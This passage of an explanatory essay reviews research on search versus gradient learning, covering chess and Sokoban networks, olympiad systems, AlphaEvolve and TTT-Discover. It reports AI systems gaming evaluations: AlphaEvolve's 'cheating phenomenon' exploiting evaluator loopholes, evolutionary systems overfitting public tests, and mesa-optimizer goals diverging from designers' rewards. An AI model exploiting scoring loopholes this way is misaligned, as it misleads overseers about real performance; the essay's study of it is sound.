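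The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this rating, because nearly every game reaches positions absent from the training data. Against bots, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that human and bot ratings may not be comparable, and that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

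The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Several moves would fall into the top category, and it could switch between winning plans without completing any. The program therefore used Stockfish when the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent, so the rating against humans is not quite that of the network alone.

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. These ratings are on a separate scale from the Lichess rating against humans:

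| Player | Policy output only | Value output only | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The 270-million-weight transformer scored 2,299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap, and note that a network trained this way is unlikely to go far beyond the engine it imitates. AlphaZero avoids that limit because the search it learns from improves along with the network. The transformer's score shows that a network can compress much of what a search finds, but producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of running Stockfish without parallel processing.

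Better designs have since raised the level of play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a network that recognises some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw indefinitely. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design outperform their own networks of similar size and use less computation. But the strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search.

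According to the same paper, no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. It identified OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at chess based on a 2025 exhibition, so the comparison may have little bearing on models from late 2026.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays well without tree search might rely on rules of thumb, or it might compute future moves in its activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of look-ahead in Leela's policy network with the engine's search switched off, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

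For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change that affected the best move, and ran the network on both boards. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed board's run into the original's. If this greatly changed the network's output, that square's activations must have held information the network used to choose its move. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unexpectedly important. Copying its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. The most influential of the 61 squares without an obvious role would, on average, have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

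Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect large enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A simple predictor could identify the player's later move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network represents several lines of play, though how far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

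The interventions changed the network's choice of move, which is good evidence that look-ahead contributes to its play. The evidence comes only from puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

A network that has learned to look ahead can also reach the right answer in a middle layer and still output a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted a move from each of the network's layers. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, often away from a sacrifice. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

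In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so comparing those two positions, one move deep, would have corrected the mistake. An outer search is therefore useful even when the network has learned to look ahead, because it uses evaluations that the network's choice of move doesn't always reflect.

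Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar weakness in a newer Leela network. The network handles candidate moves along largely separate internal pathways, which resembles considering them in parallel. In one position, it gave an immediate checkmate by the queen a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence.

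### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

A complete plan is easier to see in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure.

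Bush and colleagues trained simple predictors to infer from the activations for each square which way the agent would later push a box off it. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes from both ends at once and replaced any that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers edited a route, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examined a very similar network with only 1.29 million weights. The researchers could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Giving it six extra rounds of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changes faster as it circles, which suggests that training rewarded it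 for taking more time before an irreversible push.

Planning isn't necessarily search, however. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for generating several plans, predicting their results and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gave evidence that the network is closer to that definition than earlier work had shown. It used the network's weights to work out how routes grow. Two routes for the same box can exist at once, and the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, a form of backtracking that lets an alternative take over. Clearing the stored values in the 59 channels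 that hold routes cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

Gradient descent thus produced a network that can plan in an environment where moves are discrete and mistakes are permanent. During training, however, the network could restart after every failure, as a robot can in a simulator.

Language models can backtrack in the text they generate. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan to the "aha moments" in which DeepSeek-R1 corrects its own reasoning. The evidence for language models is mostly about behaviour, and the word "Wait" can appear without any reconsideration, as when Zhang and colleagues inserted it by rule.

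### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training might well produce networks that search. A search procedure with a simple goal can be much shorter than a list of good responses to every situation, so a training process biased toward compact solutions would tend to produce such a procedure.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay from August 2022, disputes this. Programmers like short programs because they save programming time, and they often let the computer do extra work in exchange. A network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, no matter how short its program is. Any computation it uses on candidates that it then rejects can't be used to calculate a good answer directly. The essay therefore argues that gradient descent should produce something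 more like a thermostat, which responds to its input, than a program that compares many possibilities.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. A 15-layer network doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every resulting position as thoroughly as it evaluates the current one. AlphaGo Zero's outer search can run the whole network again for each new position.

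One commenter on the essay replied that search and rules of thumb can be combined, with the rules narrowing the choice to a few candidates. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but wouldn't call a process search-like if most of the work went into picking the candidates. Another commenter used "search" for any general method of turning a goal into a plan, and pointed out that people solve hard problems mainly through subproblems and analogies. Under the author's narrower definition, a person who considers only a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching. A third commenter objected that a bundle of rules of thumb could not design a steam engine without generations of trial and error. The author gave more credit to culture, through which people accumulate knowledge.

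In the comments on the essay, its author doubted that AlphaZero's policy network searched, while a commenter was sure that it did. Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a network of that type, but nobody has found anything like a tree of thousands of positions inside one. The essay also made an exception for randomised mazes, which have few shortcuts to learn, and Sokoban is similar.

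The argument is weakest for models that reason in writing. It depends on a fixed amount of computation, but these models can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem, and reinforcement learning can reward them for using the extra length well. Considering and rejecting a candidate then uses more tokens but doesn't reduce the computation available for each later step. The essay predates these models, so it is better evidence about what happens within a single pass than about learned search in general.

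### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison between outer search and written reasoning, because Google DeepMind entered different kinds of systems in 2024 and 2025. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

AlphaProof (2024) worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, searched over possible proof steps as AlphaZero searches over moves, and trained on each verified proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth (Google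 DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a language model working in ordinary mathematical prose had achieved a gold-medal result. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, notes that an OpenAI model got the same score and that both models solved every problem except the sixth.

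| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score out of 42 | 28, one below gold | 35, gold |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal language | The official wording |
| Time | From under a minute to three days per problem | Within the contest limit |
| Computer-checked proofs | Yes | No |

The later result shows that a gold medal didn't require a search over formal proof steps. But it can't show how much search matters, because the problems were different, the underlying language model was newer, and AlphaProof had kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

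The second system, Deep Think, may also have used outer search. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that it explores several possible solutions at the same time before settling on an answer. This is an outer search over whole solutions if engineers programmed the model to start several attempts and compare them, but learned search if the model learned when to branch and what to discard. AI systems have since solved open research problems, but the same ambiguity applies to any system whose developers don't say how it divides its computation between the two kinds of search.

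### A search program that the model writes itself

A language model with access to a computer can also run the search on the computer instead of working through it in its own text. Consider a Sokoban level with 64 squares and four boxes. There are about 635,000 ways to place the boxes and at most 60 squares left for the player, so the level has at most about 38 million arrangements. That is far too many to examine in writing, but an ordinary computer can check them all. The model only has to write a short program that starts from the opening arrangement, tries every move and stops when all the boxes are on targets.

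This search has features of both outer search and learned search. It runs outside the network, in code that no gradient passes through, but the algorithm and the decision to use it came from the model's weights, which were trained by gradient descent, rather than from a person.

The network needed another machine to find the answer, so it fails on the strictest reading of "sufficient". That reading seems too strict for a dispute about superintelligence, since using a computer doesn't show that a mathematician isn't intelligent enough for mathematics. A model that reliably writes its own searches is a counterexample to the claim that people must add search to a gradient-trained network by hand. Writing the program is easy for Sokoban, because its rules are exact and its solutions are easy to recognise. For a question such as which scientific theory to pursue, the model would also have to devise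 a test of success, whether it wrote the search itself or people placed it inside an evolutionary search over programs.

### Where the objective sits

Where the search happens also affects how easily people can identify a system's goal. In an outer search, engineers write the evaluator. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator rewards a win under the rules of Go, and AlphaProof's accepts a proof that Lean has checked. Anyone can read these tests and argue about whether they measure the right thing.

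Hubinger and colleagues call a system that learns to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning a mesa-optimizer, and warn that its goals may differ from the ones its designers rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues present their Sokoban network as a real, harmless example. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the 2025 study found that the values the network attaches to routes don't reflect their length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because shorter routes connect to their targets first. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make it choose the longer of two routes. In a system with more at stake, a substitute goal that matched the intended one throughout training could lead to different behaviour outside it.

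A program written by the model falls between tree search around a network and search learned inside it. People can read the program's objective, but the model chose it. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that an AI that writes code to solve problems might even be riskier than one trained to act directly, because it would tend to write programs as humans do, using exhaustive search to pursue a simple, brittle goal.

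Outer search isn't fully transparent either. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules give a score only for finished games. A simulation usually stops long before the game ends, so the search uses the network's learned value estimate in place of the result. The network's move probabilities also steer the search towards some moves over others. People can read the scoring rules, but most of the judgements that guide the search are in the network's weights.

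## Evolutionary search over programs written by a language model

AlphaEvolve is a 2025 Google DeepMind system that Ok gives as an example of artificial evolution. Like AlphaGo Zero, it uses outer search, but it searches over whole programs instead of moves. Programs are discrete, since changing one character can stop a program from running, so this is a fair test of premise 4, that gradient-free search escapes the limits of gradient learning. But AlphaEvolve also contains a gradient-trained network, and its successes alone don't show whether the search or the network is responsible.

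### The AlphaEvolve loop

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a run works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some programs from its store.
2. It puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions.
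3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best of the correct ones go into the store.

AlphaEvolve selects programs for variety as well as score, because a database of only the top scorers could soon fill up with near copies of one program. One method keeps several separate populations, called islands. Another, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into classes by features such as length and keeps the best in each class. A short program that scores 70 can then be kept alongside a long one that scores 90, and the short one may be easier to improve.

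Gradient descent trained the language model before the search began. During the search the model is frozen, and earlier attempts affect it only through the prompt. The store, the selection rule and the evaluator use no gradients. Unlike blind mutations, the model's edits draw on the logic of the earlier programs and on the user's advice, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues point out in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025).

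Erdős' minimum overlap problem, from 1955, is typical of the problems that suit AlphaEvolve. The goal is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that, when every number in the second group is subtracted from every number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four differences that occur once each. Dividing these counts by n, which is 2 here, gives 1 and 0.5.

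As n grows, the best possible ratio approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had proved that it lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. Any valid construction gives an upper limit on the constant, and AlphaEvolve found one that lowered the limit to 0.380924.

The language model usually doesn't write such constructions directly. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program in the store is itself a search procedure, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The search procedures that the language model writes run inside an outer search that people built.

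Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. For example, in finite spaces of three, four and five dimensions, it found slightly smaller Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In one case, Google DeepMind's Deep Think proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof put the proof in a form a computer could check. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for multiplying matrices.

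These successes support premise 4 less than they seem to, because AlphaEvolve benefits from a smooth score even though it doesn't need gradients. Georgiev and colleagues report that it excels when programs can improve a smooth score step by step, and sometimes struggles otherwise. One of their problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. They could have scored an arrangement by the number of touching pairs, but this number doesn't change when two cylinders move from five centimetres apart to one. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

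### How much the evolution adds

The choice of language model affects the results. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and benefits from the best available models. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a fairly easy problem, and never found the most elaborate constructions on a harder one. Adding some calls to a cheap model could still improve a search that used a strong one, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were different.

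To isolate the contribution of evolution, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods. In independent sampling, a language model writes many separate programs and the best one wins. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran successfully, and writes another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents. All three used models from the same family and had a budget of $20 per problem. These are six of the nine mathematical problems they tried:

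| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
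| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues include AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. They had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

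Changing the problem had a much larger effect than changing the search. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. This human-designed reformulation improved the result by more than ten times as much as the searches had. Prompts mattered too. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

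The simple methods still search, since they keep the best of many samples, and the sampled programs can run searches of their own. So the result counts against elaborate selection rules, not against search in general. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of such rules in *CODEEVOLVE*. Their evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions, and they attribute its best results to how its components work together. But a comparison between evolutionary systems can't show that evolution beats plain sampling.

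### A task where first attempts fail

Evolution made a far larger difference in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), which used it to design training set-ups. Each candidate program defines what an agent observes and what reward it gets at each step. To score a candidate, the evaluator uses it to train a new policy with PPO and measures how often the policy succeeds. Gradient descent therefore trains a network inside the evaluator, and it also trained the language model that writes the candidates.

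The medium grid-world task was to pick up one object and put it next to another. The hard one required several steps in the right order across four rooms. Jaswal and colleagues compared 30 rounds of evolution with 30 designs that the same language model wrote independently:

| Task | Mean success of independent designs | Success of the best evolved design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium grid world | 2.1% | 97% |
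| Hard grid world | 0.8% | 76% |
| Four-legged robot recovering from pushes | 21.5% | 55% |
| Robot arm following a moving target | 10.9% | 67% |

This comparison favours evolution because it sets the best evolved design against the average independent one. The best evolved design should be compared with the best independent one, which Jaswal and colleagues plot and describe as falling far short on every task. The averages confirm this for the grid worlds. Success rates can't be negative, so if 30 independent designs average 2.1 per cent, the best of them can't be much above 63 per cent, even if all the others scored zero. The same calculation gives a limit of about 24 per cent on the hard task. Evolution's lead on both grid-world tasks is therefore real, but the averages for the two robot tasks are too high to set a useful limit.

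Evolution wasn't reliable on the hard task, however. The best designs from two of the five runs reached 76 and 69 per cent, but the other three runs stayed below 10 per cent. Some of the winning scores were also partly luck. When Jaswal and colleagues retrained policies ten times with the winning designs, success fell from 67 to 45 per cent for the robot arm and from 55 to 48 per cent for the four-legged robot.

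The results probably differ from the mathematical ones because the model's first attempts are worse. A language model can often write a decent circle-packing program straight away, so taking many samples works well. Its first attempt at a training set-up usually fails, and it needs to find out why. The evolutionary runs showed the model earlier programs with their scores and error messages, while the independent samples were written without any of these. The experiment therefore shows the value of feedback and selection together. A model that kept revising a single program with the same feedback might have done as well, but Jaswal and colleagues didn't test this.

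### What happens during a run

Researchers usually publish the best program an evolutionary system finds, which gives little information about how the system found it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program in 121 runs of 100 rounds each. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

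In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. The proportion rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring a line can be useful, since the deletion may have been a failed experiment, but a search that kept a record of its failures should need to do this less often over time.

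The typical winning program descended from the starting program in six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the later progress on mathematics problems came from tuning numerical settings. They took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only those settings, using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. With 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one case, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886. Evolution may have found the useful structure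 early on, but it tuned that structure inefficiently.

The researchers also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score during a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. Any model shown the right earlier programs could therefore have made most of the improvement, and the rest depended on a lucky sample.

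### Exploiting a flawed score

Reward hacking also occurs in evolutionary search that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. This is evidence against Ok's explanation, which blames reward hacking on gradient training with a smooth abstraction of the task.

Competitive programming offers a clear test of overfitting, because contestants can try their programs on public examples but are scored on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the runs on the private tests and found that two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning that the public score improved while the private one got worse. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private score fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points on the same problem, so overfitting on it was avoidable.

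Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in evaluators instead of solving the problem. For example, some evaluators tested a condition only at separate points, although it should hold everywhere. If a function has to be positive and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between those points.

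Selection can also favor programs with inflated scores because of random error, even when the scoring has no loophole. If 100 programs are equally good and their scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they used evolutionary search to write programs that solve competition mathematics problems by calling a language model several times. The search chose programs using scores from only three noisy evaluations. On new problems, the chosen programs scored much lower than they had during the search, and lower than a simple majority vote among several answers.

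Gradient descent trained the language models in all these systems and might have taught them to look for loopholes. That could explain some of the cheating in AlphaEvolve, but not the errors that come from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, which would occur even if the candidates were random. Any process that selects strongly on an imperfect score will tend to favour candidates that the score overrates.

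### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't improve during a search, however long it runs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares it to a student who keeps guessing but never absorbs the ideas behind an assignment. The paper's system, TTT-Discover, keeps training its own model on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 solutions, the evaluator scores them, and one gradient step adjusts a small set of added weights. The model is gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and a run costs about $500.

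Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but in a search for a record only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J(θ) = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the objective favours high rewards. Suppose a safe approach always earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky approach has the lower average, 0.3. With β = 2, however, the average of e^(βR) is about 7.4 for the safe approach and 41.2 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one.

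The gradient is

∇J = E[w ∇log π], with w = e^(βR)/E[e^(βR)],

where π is the probability that the model gave to the solution. This is the score-function estimator with a different weight on each attempt, so nothing has to differentiate the program or the evaluator. Choosing β is harder. A large value can make training unstable early on, when a few attempts are far better than the rest, and a small value gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust β for each group of attempts, so that the weights are always about as concentrated as if the better half of the group shared all the weight equally.

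TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It gives each stored solution s the score

Q(s) + c P(s) √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)),

and starts from those with the highest scores. Q is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has earned, or the reward of s itself if the system hasn't tried it yet. P is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store, n counts how often the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. An untried solution gets ten times the exploration bonus of an equally ranked one that the system has used nine times. The rule comes from AlphaGo Zero's tree search, but its Q is the best result instead of the average, for the same reason as in the training objective.

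These are the results on three mathematical problems:

| Method | Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, first version | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
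| 25,600 independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set new records on the first two problems but did worse than AlphaEvolve on the third. On Erdős' problem, its improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement over the best human result, but together the two systems closed less than 3 per cent of the gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds.

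The 25,600 independent samples also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős' problem, without evolution or further training. But AlphaEvolve used different language models, from Google's Gemini 2.0 family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution. OpenEvolve is a closer match because it used gpt-oss-120b and the same number of samples. It did worse than independent sampling on Erdős' problem, but it had a handicap because its prompts grow very long and many of its answers hit the model's 32,768-token limit before they were complete. Even so, it beat independent sampling on the two autocorrelation inequalities.

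The program behind TTT-Discover's record on Erdős' problem combines gradient descent with two kinds of random search. Gradients therefore helped in training the original model, in adapting it to the problem, and in the program it wrote. Although the program is discrete, it could use gradient descent because the constructions are lists of numbers that it can adjust slightly.

### Separating training from reuse

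Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured what each component contributes on a different task, which was to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. This kernel performs a matrix operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Each version had the same number of samples:

| Training | Starting points | Running time in microseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
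| Full method | Full reuse rule | 1,203 |
| Full method | Usually the best solution so far, sometimes another | 1,329 |
| Same objective with β fixed at 2 | Full reuse rule | 1,484 |
| Ordinary average reward | Full reuse rule | 1,986 |
| None | Full reuse rule | 2,061 |
| Full method | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Ordinary average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

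The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Reusing solutions without any training cut the run time of the system's kernel by more than half, whereas training without reuse achieved almost nothing. With reuse, the full training method cut the time by a further 42 per cent, beating the human record, while training on the average reward barely helped.

This is the most direct evidence on how much search and gradient learning each contribute, and it partly supports Ok, because the stored solutions contributed more than the gradient updates. It doesn't favour elaborate evolutionary search, since a very simple rule for reusing solutions also beat the human record. The table covers only one task, apparently with one run per version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

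On a biology task, though, most of the gain came without any updates to the model. The task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity, and on one dataset independent samples scored 0.62, OpenEvolve 0.70 and TTT-Discover 0.71. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover didn't significantly beat the best human entry.

TTT-Discover needs a reward that rises gradually as solutions improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say it can't yet handle rewards that are rare or that only mark a solution right or wrong, and they call fixing this the most important direction for future work. Combining evolution-style search with gradient learning therefore hasn't removed the difficulty both have when every attempt fails.

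### Training the part that chooses what to try

Later systems in 2026 also use gradient updates during the search, but to train a separate model that directs it. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains an adviser that proposes ideas and picks the most promising, while a stronger frozen model writes the code. If one small model both chooses the ideas and writes the code, a good idea may get a low score because of a programming mistake, and training will then make the model less likely to propose it.

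They also criticise TTT-Discover's objective. Late in a search, most candidates are slight variations on the same good program, and the objective can put too much weight on a few outliers. GRPO has a different problem. It divides by the spread of the rewards, so a group in which half the rewards are 0.900 and half are 0.901 gets the same advantages as one in which half are 0 and half are 1, even if the smaller difference is only noise. Yan and colleagues compare rewards directly at first, then gradually switch to rewarding candidates for their contribution to the best result in a group. They report faster progress than the leading evolutionary system on three tasks: balancing the load across parts of a large model, recommending items, and predicting which changes improve a protein.

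In October 2026, Ma, Cao and colleagues went further in *HARNESSTTT* by training a model to write the whole working environment for a frozen model, including its instructions, its tools and the rules for when to restart a stalled search. With a frozen model of 9 billion weights, the system beat OpenEvolve on all 11 benchmark tasks. It reached 0.380919 on Erdős' problem, better than AlphaEvolve's result but worse than TTT-Discover's. When GPT-5.5, a stronger model, used the environments, it matched or beat the best reported result on nine of 14 tasks.

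In this system, a gradient-trained network designs much of the outer search, so the network is less distinct from the evolutionary process around it. Ma and colleagues warn that a rising score in any system of this kind doesn't prove that the model directing the search has learned anything, because the top score can never fall if the search always keeps its best solution. They therefore compared the trained model with a frozen one, and the trained one did better.

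### What people still supply

Even the most automated of these systems depend on people to set up the problem. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert user than with a non-expert. In one experiment, they used it to search for small Nikodym sets, in which every point of a finite space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, it fell well short of the best known construction. When they told it only how small a set was possible, it improved immediately and eventually matched the known result.

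Setting up the evaluator can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical mathematical problem, where it is usually clear what counts as a better answer.

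Jaswal and colleagues' system designs the observations and rewards that an engineer would otherwise write. But people still have to define success, and Jaswal and colleagues expect the search to become much harder when nobody can measure it reliably.

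## What evidence would settle the question

The dispute over gradient descent also needs an agreed measure of success. Gradient learning is sufficient if at least one gradient-trained system can outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, so building one would prove it. Proving that gradient learning is insufficient requires showing that no such system is possible. A finite number of failures can't prove that, because the next network might be larger or better trained.

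### What a success or a failure would prove

A network that reached superintelligence while answering in a single pass would prove that gradient-based deep learning is enough on the strictest reading, and therefore on the looser ones too. A superintelligent language model inside a search loop that engineers built would prove much less, since Ok already expects networks to work well in such loops.

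Failures can still make it less likely that gradient-based deep learning is enough. Suppose someone considers the defenders' and sceptics' views equally likely. The defenders give the next model a 60 per cent chance of passing some test, and the sceptics give it 10 per cent. A pass would raise the probability that the defenders are right from 50 to 86 per cent. A failure would lower it to 31 per cent, and failures on three unrelated tests with the same odds would lower it to 8 per cent. The calculation is only fair if both sides give their numbers before the test.

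A claim that deep learning is insufficient can be tested only if it specifies a task, a budget and what "sufficient" means. Ok's conclusion specifies none of these. Chollet's 2017 forecast about code was easier to test because it specified the task and allowed any amount of data, so *Zero2Repo* could count as evidence against it. A testable version of Ok's claim might be that no language model with frozen weights and no outer search will beat an experienced player at an unfamiliar board game within 20 games and $1,000 of computing. If one did, Ok could reply that some other task is harder, but would then have to name that task.

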